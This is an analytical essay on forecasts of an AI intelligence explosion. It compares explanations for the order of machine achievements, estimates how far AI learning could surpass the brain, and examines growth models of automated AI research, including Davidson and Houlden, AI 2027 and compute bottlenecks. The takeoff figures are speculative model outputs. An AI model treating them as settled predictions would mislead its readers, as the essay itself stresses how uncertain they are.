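| Freedom from biological constraints | Wheels on roads, long-range aircraft, ammonia | Robots on rough ground | Fast, because the work is already on computers |
| Brute force on a key variable | The first aeroplane, Deep Blue, image recognition | Insect-sized robots | Fast while laboratories can add chips |
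| Simple theory | Flight, ammonia | Neural networks, directed evolution | Slow, because researchers rely on trial and error |
| Cheap, fast and clear feedback | Chess, image recognition, computer code | Share prices | Fast on small experiments, slow on ideas that need large ones |
| Integration of many parts | Running, the liver | Chips, airliners | Good single steps, poor whole projects |
| Money and demand | Chips, reversible computing | Ammonia, self-driving cars | Fast |
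| Length of selection | Chess, software, household chores | Ammonia, flight, communication | Fast, because research is a recent skill |

Most of the cases are no help in choosing between the explanations. Chess was automated early, but almost every explanation predicts this, because chess has complete rules and instant feedback, rewards brute force, and has been played for only about 1,500 years. The useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes. Ammonia synthesis is evidence against the explanation based on length of selection and for those based on theory and feedback. Share prices are evidence that money and feedback aren't sufficient, since traders have plenty of both.

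Machines helped prove the Riemann hypothesis 29 years after they beat the world chess champion. The length of natural selection can't explain this delay either, because proving theorems and playing chess are both far too recent for selection to have shaped them. A mathematician has far more possible next steps than a chess player, so brute force took longer to work in mathematics.

The explanations also make different predictions about AI research. Four predict that it will be fast, simple theory predicts that it will be slow, and feedback and integration predict that its speed will depend on the kind of work. Counting the explanations on each side would be a mistake because several rest on the same few cases. The most useful contrast is between length of selection, which treats all research as one recent skill, and feedback, which predicts large differences between research tasks.

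### The order of achievements

The order in which engineers have built machine abilities does not closely match the order in which evolution produced them, which was seeing and moving, then talking, then mathematics. It also does not closely match the roughly reverse order that Moravec's paradox implies. The ages below are approximate, and the last column dates one clear achievement in each area.

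| Ability | Approximate age | Machine achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5,000 years | 1950s: faster than people |
| Chess | 1,500 years | 1997: beat the world champion |
| Recognizing objects by sight | 500 million years | 2015: matched a person on ImageNet |
| Language | Over 100,000 years | Early 2020s: wrote fluent prose |
| Running on legs | Over 350 million years | April 2026: beat the human half-marathon record |
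| Proving theorems | 2,500 years | November 2026: helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Skilled use of hands | Tens of millions of years | Household chores still unsolved |

These seven abilities make 21 pairs. Machines mastered the more recently evolved ability first in 12 of the pairs, as Moravec would expect, and the older one first in the other nine. With so few examples, 12 out of 21 is about what chance would produce. A different choice of achievements would change the count, which is Narayanan's complaint about the paradox.

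Four of the nine exceptions involve vision, and the date when machines matched people at it is disputable. Systems that matched people on ImageNet still could not see as well as people do. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes an informal test in which staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and gave AI systems the assembly manual. The leading models correctly identified the step that first used a given part only about 40% of the time. If the date for vision is moved from 2015 to sometime after 2026, machines will have mastered the more recent ability first in 15 or 16 of the 21 pairs, depending on whether vision or chores come last. The paradox would then fit the data considerably better, so the verdict on it depends largely on what counts as matching people at vision.

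Some researchers did try to follow evolution's order. In the 1980s, Brooks began building robots that sensed and acted without any central model of the world, leaving reasoning for later. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) cites a standard AI textbook for three problems with these robots. They failed when they had to combine sensor readings from different times, they were difficult to give new tasks, and their designers found them hard to understand once many simple parts interacted. Commercial robots usually have several layers of control instead, and only the lowest reacts directly to the sensors.

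AI developers could follow a different order than evolution did because they trained their systems on what people had already written. A language model learns the results of thousands of years of mathematics without a body or a childhood. Developers therefore skipped the stage that corresponds to *Homo erectus*, and Yudkowsky's prediction about a short final step does not apply to them.

Skipping the early stages may still cause problems. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) proposes that Moravec's paradox and the unreliability of language models have the same cause. Children first learn simple things about space, objects and other people, then build complex abilities on them. Language models learned complex reasoning from text and may never have acquired the simple abilities. If so, larger models trained in the same way might keep making elementary mistakes.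 The miscounted mugs and misread positions in Humanity's First Exam fit this idea, although the best models made few such mistakes on a single try. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that missing basic skills need not prevent advanced work in mathematics, where a computer can catch the errors, but nothing may alert an AI researcher to a misread graph.

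## How far learning could improve beyond the brain

If AI systems take over AI research, they can keep improving AI software until it reaches its effective limits, the best performance any software could achieve with a fixed amount of computation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far away those limits are, using the human brain as a milestone. They first estimated how much more efficiently a person learns than an AI system does, then how much more efficiently an ideal system could learn than a person.

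### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning uses 10²⁴ FLOP. They multiplied Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would give 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

This figure covers one person's learning and leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain. Figures for AI systems have a similar gap, because "training compute" usually means the final training run, without the experiments that came before it (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*).

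Christiano's estimate of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for a human-level training run is consistent with the same lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. An AI system that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to learn as much would take 10²⁴ × 1,000 = 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and one that needs 10,000 times as much would take 10²⁸ FLOP.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Christiano tried to check the size of the gap by counting signals. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so a synapse that receives one signal per second receives about a billion in round numbers. A language model that learns from ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) can use each parameter ten trillion times, or 10,000 times for each signal the synapse receives. Christiano was confident that the gap was at least three or four orders of magnitude, and this count gave him a reason to expect one besides his comparisons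 with leaves, muscles and eyes.

### The training runs of 2026

AI developers have now reached 10²⁷ FLOP. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and just under 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore passed the middle estimate for a human lifetime in 2022. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) puts the largest runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and says that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All these numbers are estimates because the laboratories do not publish them.

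Christiano's figure looks fairly accurate in hindsight. AI systems trained in runs of about this size write most of the code at the leading laboratories. But they still fail at some household chores and have had mixed results in open-ended research, so they are not human-level in every respect.

Their developers also had better methods than those of 2023. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson and Houlden cite, training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, which is a factor of about 20 in three years. If Christiano's estimate assumed 2023 methods, GPT-6 Astra's effective compute is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well above that estimate.

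The forecast was also easy to get roughly right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, so an error of a factor of ten in computation would have shifted the predicted date by less than a year and a half. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence that engineers' record with solar panels and artificial hearts can predict anything about learning.

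### Seven ways to learn better than a person

Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first system that could fully automate AI research would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that the data centers then under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the current growth rate, developers would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028.

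A system that needs 10²⁸ FLOP to learn what a person learns with 10²⁴ is four orders of magnitude less efficient. Davidson and Houlden, who credit the argument to the researcher Carl Shulman, widened this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude. Dividing 10²⁸ by the lifetime figures from Carlsmith's full range also gives two to six. If the first such system needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap would be one order of magnitude smaller.

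They then listed seven ways in which a system could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000 | People take in very little data for the size of their brains |
| More relevant data | 3–10 | Experts spend at most eight hours a day learning their subject |
| Better data | 3–300 | Most teaching material is far from ideal |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | Signals are slow and synapses can use only local information |
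| The best of human variation | 3–10 | Some people learn much better than others |
| Better learning rules | 3–30 | Evolution searches blindly |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | People have to share what they know through language |

Physical constraints limit which learning methods a brain can use. Signals take time to cross it, so a method that needs constant exchange between distant regions would be slow. A synapse changes according to what happens near it, while a neural network's training program can work out how every parameter contributed to an error and adjust them all. Unlike a brain, a network can also use the same parameters in many places. Computers are constrained too, especially in fetching numbers from memory. Evolution also shaped the brain's structure and its learning method together, whereas automated researchers would at first have to use existing chips.

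Davidson and Houlden roughly estimated that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would be worth 30 IQ points. They thought developers might gain 100 points by combining all the favorable differences between people, which would be worth 2^(100/30), or about ten times the computation. The conversion is very speculative, because IQ tests measure people by their rank in a population. Under the normal distribution used for IQ scores, fewer than one person alive would be expected to have an IQ of 200.

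Multiplying the seven low estimates gives

10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 7,290,

or about four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ones gives

100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9 × 10¹³,

or about 14. Davidson and Houlden found the upper figure extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between the AI system and a person gives a total of 6 to 16.

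They meant this as room for better performance with the same computation. A system at the top of the range would perform as if its developers had used 10²⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the original methods. That is 1,000 times Cotra's estimate for all the animal nervous systems in evolutionary history, and 17 orders of magnitude beyond any run developers have tried. Nobody knows whether performance would keep improving over that many orders of magnitude of effective compute.

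Davidson and Houlden expected much less room for reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Developers could not train a human-level system with only the computation GPT-4 uses to produce a single word, however clever their methods.

### Overlapping gains

There is good reason to suspect double counting. Developers who give a system more relevant data also give it better data. The freedom to adjust every parameter at once appears under physical constraints, but it is also a better learning rule. Better coordination is a different kind of gain, because it lets a group achieve more without making any member learn more from the same computation.

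One way to remove the overlap is to count relevance and quality as one gain, count physical constraints and learning rules as another, and leave out coordination. With the wider range from each pair, the total gain is 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 at the low end and 100,000 × 300 × 100 × 10 = 3 × 10¹⁰ at the high end, or 2.4 to 10.5 orders of magnitude. The high end is close to the 10 that Davidson and Houlden chose, but they left their low end at four, although double counting would inflate both ends.

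Multiplying all the low estimates together, and then all the high ones, also exaggerates the spread, because the gains are very unlikely to all be at their minimum or all at their maximum. If the gains are independent, most combinations fall near the middle, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude for the four combined ranges. That is close to the middle of Davidson and Houlden's own range of 4 to 10. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who is too optimistic about one gain is likely to be too optimistic about the rest.

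Some of the gains would also use up computation. If AI systems write the ideal textbooks, the computation used to write and check them counts as part of training. Davidson and Houlden acknowledged that developers might have to use a lot of computation to produce good data, which they did not need to do when they could take text from the internet.

Another reason for caution is that the largest improvement in training efficiency Davidson and Houlden could find was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for systems at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But they also thought that the gains from better learning rules, or from escaping the brain's physical constraints, could exceed their upper estimates. They said the whole inventory involved a fair amount of guesswork.

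### Whether the brain is short of data

The gain from more data is by far the largest, and Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of it on research into language models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, named after one of their models. They found that to make the best use of a given amount of computation, developers should scale parameters and training data in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

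By this standard, the brain gets far too little data. Davidson and Houlden treated its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assumed that it takes in one data point per second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. Twenty data points per synapse would be 2 × 10¹⁵, which a person would need about 63 million years to take in at that rate.

The Chinchilla researchers fitted a formula to their experiments:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

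where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, *E* the error that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* constants. With the brain's numbers and the published constants, the shortage of data accounts for more than 99% of the avoidable error. A much smaller network with somewhat more data would do just as well by this formula. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked out the saving for Davidson and Houlden, found that it would need 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

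Taken literally, this result is absurd, because it implies that a network trained with about as much compute as GPT-1 could be as capable as a person. Reducing 10²⁴ FLOP by 4.5 orders of magnitude leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-1 in 2018. When Bhatia asked GPT-1 to complete a sentence about what Albert Einstein is known for, it produced a rambling story in which Albert answers the telephone, takes a shower and picks up a bottle of wine.

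Davidson and Houlden can reply that they need only the ratio. A network that learned by the brain's methods would be much better than GPT-1 at every size, and it might still gain 4.5 orders of magnitude from a better balance between size and data. They accepted that the best balance for a brain might be completely different, so they set their low estimate of the gain at a factor of ten.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters varies even among language models. Nesov uses 240 tokens per parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla figure, for models that activate only a thirtieth of their parameters for each token. A commenter on his post objected to extrapolating from Chinchilla because most of its experiments used around 10²¹ FLOP, and cited later work in which the best ratio rises as models grow. Nesov replied that he relied on measured ratios more than on the formula, but he still had to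 extrapolate them to runs far larger than the experiments.

A deeper problem with shrinking the brain is that its size may be the reason it can learn from so few examples. If so, an engineer who made it a thousand times smaller and gave it more data would lose some of the efficiency that made it worth copying. Christiano described the brain as using a lot of computation on each piece of data and seeing very little data in total. He doubted that developers would arrive at a similar combination by extending the trends in language models.

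The overall estimate depends heavily on the gain from more data. Without it, only three of the four ranges remain, and the room for improvement over human learning falls to between 1.4 and 5.5 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who expects more than about six orders of magnitude has to believe either that something like the Chinchilla laws applies to brains or that the other gains are larger than Davidson and Houlden supposed.

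### What flaws in evolved designs show

Davidson and Houlden supported their estimate for better learning rules with an example from anatomy. A nerve in the giraffe runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. No engineer would choose that route, but giraffes inherited it from short-necked ancestors, and evolution could change it only in small steps.

The giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve shows that evolution can get stuck with a poor layout, but not how much performance the giraffe loses. The few metres of unnecessary nerve use extra tissue and delay signals, but the giraffe can still swallow and make sounds. The brain probably has similar inherited flaws, but they can't support a factor of 30 without evidence of how much better a brain would learn without them.

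Where engineers have measured efficiency, their gains over other evolved designs look modest. The gain is perhaps nothing in powered flight, a factor of two or three in making ammonia and storing energy from sunlight, and one or two orders of magnitude for the best possible conventional chips. If learning followed this pattern, engineers would surpass the brain by a factor of between 1 and 100, well short of the four to ten orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden estimate.

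Learning might still be an exception. Flight and ammonia production have well-understood physical limits, and evolution came fairly close to them. No one has derived a comparable limit for how much a system can learn from a given amount of computation. People also learn skills that natural selection never favored, such as arithmetic, at which chips are vastly more efficient than brains. Neural network research is at least as recent a skill as arithmetic, although it draws on a much wider range of abilities.

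Another argument, from Davidson and Houlden, is that the genome limits the brain's learning algorithm to about a billion bits, while AI systems could write far more complicated ones. But Christiano guesses that the method for training a modern AI system takes up only several million bits, so developers are still far from the genome's limit. Either simple algorithms are good enough, or developers have not yet learned to write complicated ones that work better.

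### Learning from little data

Improvement up to the brain's level is easier to believe in than improvement beyond it, because the brain shows that a physical system can learn that well, though not that engineers can build one soon. Christiano thought human learning was much better in many ways than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that developers use to train neural networks. He attributed the advantage to a complicated mixture of factors, so researchers might have to discover many separate improvements rather than one missing idea.

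The brain's clearest advantage is sample efficiency. Christiano said that a person needs far less data to become an expert than any AI system would on a plausible extension of current trends. Nesov estimates that the largest model in 2026 used 1.3 trillion parameters for each token and was trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so by his estimates the model learned from about 170 trillion tokens, or 170,000 times the billion data points that Davidson and Houlden attribute to a person.

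This ratio depends on what counts as a data point. Burden cites an estimate of 10 megabits per second for the optic nerve, which is far more than one word's worth of information each second. At that rate, one eye would send the brain about 10¹⁶ bits in a billion seconds, or a little over 10¹⁵ bytes. At roughly four bytes per token, 170 trillion tokens contain about 7 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is less than one eye would send, so by this count people have no advantage.

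But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and very little of it is about mathematics or programming. People who are blind from birth also become experts in these subjects, so learning them doesn't require all that visual data. On the other hand, a language model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages in the same training run, while a human expert learns one or two fields. A fair comparison would give both the same material in a single subject and test them on the same problems. Without such a test, we don't know the real gap in sample efficiency, which could be much smaller than 170,000-fold.

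Developers can also separate a model's training from what it learns afterward. In the Artificial Analysis robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most of its attempts after practicing each task five times. Its original training took an enormous amount of data, but it needed very little to adapt to a new body. Human learning similarly builds on evolution, which has already shaped a child's brain at birth. Comparing a model's training with a human lifetime therefore puts the model at some disadvantage, because its training starts from random parameters.

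Until now, developers have made up for poor sample efficiency by adding data, but Nesov expects suitable training data to start running short in 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would have less than a quarter of the data it could use, and a still larger run in 2031 would have a fifteenth. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but Nesov is unsure how much the shortage would reduce the benefit of a larger run.

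AI research is short of some kinds of data. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments, but it can afford only a few of its largest training runs each year. Human researchers have to judge from those few results which ideas work at full scale. An automated researcher that needed thousands of examples could not learn to do this. Christiano raised a similar problem about jobs that take a month.

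If training efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate of about half an order of magnitude per year, human researchers would need roughly eight years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude with the brain. In 2023 Christiano expected slower progress, three or four orders of magnitude by 2040, because he thought the easy discoveries would run out. Automated researchers could shorten either period if their extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

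## Models of how fast automated research would improve AI

Forecasters have used growth equations from economics to estimate whether the feedback from automated research would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Many writers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, avoid the term because some people apply it to any such feedback and others only to feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. In the looser sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's own AI development.

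### The growth equation

Davidson and Houlden modeled a laboratory that has just automated all its AI research. They assumed it replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so its research labor grows 900-fold. The laboratory gets no new chips, and all further progress comes from software.

The growing quantity in the model is *S*, the quality of AI software. *S* doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI system would. Apart from constants, the model has three equations:

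growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ / *S*^β

*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

*L* = *S*

Here *R* is the total research input, *L* the research labor and *C* the computation available for experiments, which stays fixed. The exponent λ is below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. A β above zero means improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

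Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates are 0.6 for λ, 0.25 for β and 0.5 for α. When software doubles, research labor doubles with it, which by itself would make software grow 2^(0.6 × 0.5), or 1.23, times as fast. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which slows growth by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19. Overall, software grows about 3.5% faster, so the next doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last.

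For the general rule, let *p* = λα. The returns to software research are then *r* = *p*/β, and

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it is below 1, progress slows even though AI systems are doing all the research. The table shows the effect for *p* = 0.3 and Davidson and Houlden's lowest, middle and highest values of *r*. They estimated that software has recently doubled every three months by their measure. Their middle estimate of the initial speed-up, eightfold, would shorten that to about 11 days.

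| *r* | Each doubling time compared with the last | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 11 days | 260 days |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 11 days | 8 days |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 11 days | 2.5 days |

If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling times would add up to only about 11 months, and software would become infinitely good within a year. Davidson and Houlden prevent this impossible result by setting a ceiling at the effective limits, which they estimate from an inventory of possible gains to be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. An *r* that starts at 1.2 drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for just under two orders of magnitude and then slows.

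Davidson and Houlden warn that this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from its limits, because further gains require enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of those limits. In an online discussion of their paper, one of them accepted that the range for the limits should be much wider, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

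### The initial speed-up and the results

The speed of software progress right after full automation is separate from *r*. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8.

Davidson and Houlden could choose from several estimates of the speed-up from automation. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become about five times as fast. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computation, they translated this into a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the result was 28-fold. Other researchers said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation, which implied a 21-fold speed-up.

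The growth equation itself gives a factor of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed helps more than numbers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all these figures, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

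Running the model many times, with parameter values drawn at random from their ranges, gave roughly a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year and roughly a 20% chance of at least ten. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. The model's years are measured at the recent overall pace of progress, so three of them require six years' worth of software progress.

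That conversion makes it possible to check how much the feedback loop contributes. Suppose that software progress speeds up once, on the day of full automation, and then stays at the new speed. Three years of progress in one year requires a sixfold speed-up. Under Davidson and Houlden's log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, the chance of a speed-up at least that large is ln(32/6)/ln(32/2), or 60%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each of their results.

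| Progress | Period | Chance in the model | Chance with a constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds of rapid progress, because the model runs that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out. The best-known results therefore depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. The loop matters much more over shorter periods, and it doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months.

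When Davidson and Houlden also required the laboratory to shorten its training runs as progress sped up, the results hardly changed. When they instead had automation arrive gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They attribute the rise to the higher returns and more distant limits they assumed for the earlier starting point.

### Where the estimate of *r* comes from

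Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Davidson and Houlden started from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presented to a wider audience. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. After allowing for growth in the number of researchers, Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* at about 1.4, then made five adjustments.

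| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterward |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training too | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines to design methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The result is so close to 1 that a small change in any step could reverse the forecast. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden used a factor of 2, which lies between estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, *r* would have been about 1.0.

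Rapid progress alone doesn't show that *r* is high. Programs for linear programming, a common method of planning and scheduling, took over six years to double in efficiency. But relatively few people worked on them, and Davidson and Houlden report an *r* of 1.1, not far below the figure for image recognition, which improved about eight times as fast.

Estimates of *r* also depend on the method used. Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data on Stockfish, the chess program. Its efficiency grew 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23%. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, but that shortcut is valid only when both have been growing steadily for a long time. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the data, they got an *r* of 0.83. A forecaster would predict accelerating progress from the first estimate but a slowdown from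 the second.

For most software, the data are too poor for the full method. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting how many people had published papers, and their results depended on which papers they included. They also examined 66 years of data on American productivity and could not show statistically that more research had made productivity grow faster. More research probably helps, but data that can't confirm this are a weak basis for an exact value of *r*.

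### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a faster takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people). Its median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more months to superintelligence in every field. Davidson and Houlden very roughly equate this with ten years of progress in 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

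*AI 2027* lists a series of milestones and estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help. It then shortens these times to account for the expected speed-up from automation. In this calculation, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

Eight months later, AI Futures Project published a slower forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Research taste means choosing good directions and experiments and learning the right lessons from results. Once AI systems write all the code, further improvements in coding make less and less difference, because the laboratory runs short of computation for experiments. Better taste still helps, since it gets more out of each experiment.

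In the model, three things determine whether improving taste alone can make progress accelerate: how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than average ones, how quickly AI systems gain taste, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With middle values for all three, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they accelerate at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Takeoff can be quick even without this effect because the model, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, lets the supply of chips grow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

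In 2026 the AI Futures Project began to forecast an earlier but slower takeoff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, the group began to include the time it takes to train a new system before a laboratory can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. One forecaster also gave a 25% chance that unknown steps that must happen one after another would stretch any takeoff to at least six months. The group estimated that events since the publication of *AI 2027* had moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario.

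The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and many of their values are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight parameters. In most of this simpler model's simulations, AI software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035, without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. Very large gains therefore don't depend on either of these dramatic assumptions, though in this model they take years.

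### Computation for experiments

Researchers disagree most sharply about how much a laboratory could improve AI without more chips. Davidson and Houlden expect a burst of software progress of at least several orders of magnitude. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2025 that such a burst was unlikely to exceed one order of magnitude.

One reason for doubt is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a laboratory has just enough chips for its researchers' experiments, and its research labor then grows 900-fold. If the elasticity is zero, the new researchers can only wait for chips, and research input doesn't grow. If it is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and labor and computation have equal weight,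 research input grows 30-fold, the square root of 900.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and computation and got opposite results from two models. In their main model, labor could easily replace computation. When they accounted for frontier experiments requiring more computation as AI systems grow, the elasticity fell to about zero. They had little data on how much computation laboratories use for research or how much they pay researchers, so the results mainly show that the estimate depends heavily on whether progress needs experiments at full scale.

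Even an elasticity of 1 may be too low for progress to accelerate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave computation about two thirds of the weight in research and labor one third. If only labor grows, the effective returns are about a third as high, which is below 1 in their estimate.

Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives labor a weight of one half. If computation for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers in the past, a freeze on computation would therefore cut *r* in half, from 4 to 2. They reduced it only to 3. If they had reduced it to 2 and then made the same proportional changes, their median for *r* would have been about 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

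They chose the smaller reduction partly because they think that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that laboratories have not been able to run more of these over time because each one keeps getting more expensive. Past progress therefore can't have come from a growing number of them. Another reason is that many improvements made after the main training need little computation. Lifland adds that a laboratory with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that requires fewer chips.

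These are plausible ways around the shortage, but nobody has measured how much progress they would allow. In a paper with seven other economists, METR's researchers considered shortages of data, chips and experiments, any of which could stop an acceleration. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these shortages and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### One number for many abilities

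Most of these models use a single number to represent how well AI systems can do research. Davidson and Houlden call theirs an "abstract scalar". This simplification hides the components that are slower than the rest.

A researcher might spend 100 days on a project, 50 of them writing code and 50 finding out which results will hold up in larger systems. If an AI system did the coding 100 times as fast but the rest no faster, the project would take 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 days, so it would finish 1.98 times as fast. If the AI system did the coding a million times as fast, the project would still take just over 50 days.

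Averaging the speed-ups of the two parts would give (100 + 1)/2, or 50.5. Multiplying them with equal weights, as Davidson and Houlden's equation does with labor and computation, would give the square root of 100, or 10. Both numbers are far too high for this project because neither part can replace the other. The effect of automation depends heavily on how much of the work is not automated. If coding had taken 90 of the 100 days, the project would finish 9.2 times as fast.

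The laboratory could run many such projects at once, which would help if the projects were independent. But if researchers need the results of one project before they can choose the next, each round still takes 50 days.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the usual model's single number with two, capability and efficiency. In the usual model, enough weak researchers are as good as one strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they get done on those tasks with a given amount of computation.

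In this model, progress accelerates only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above 1. If only efficiency grows, AI systems do their tasks ever faster, but the people doing the remaining tasks hold up the research. If only capability grows, AI systems can do more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips and the same amount of AI labor over them.

Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli arrived at a main estimate of 3.45 for the return on capability, which is well above 1.

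The return on efficiency was only 1.07, the ratio of annual growth in efficiency (0.92) to annual growth in the research workforce (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. Individual estimates of efficiency growth ranged from 0.09 to 1.17, which would put the return between 0.1 and 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training.

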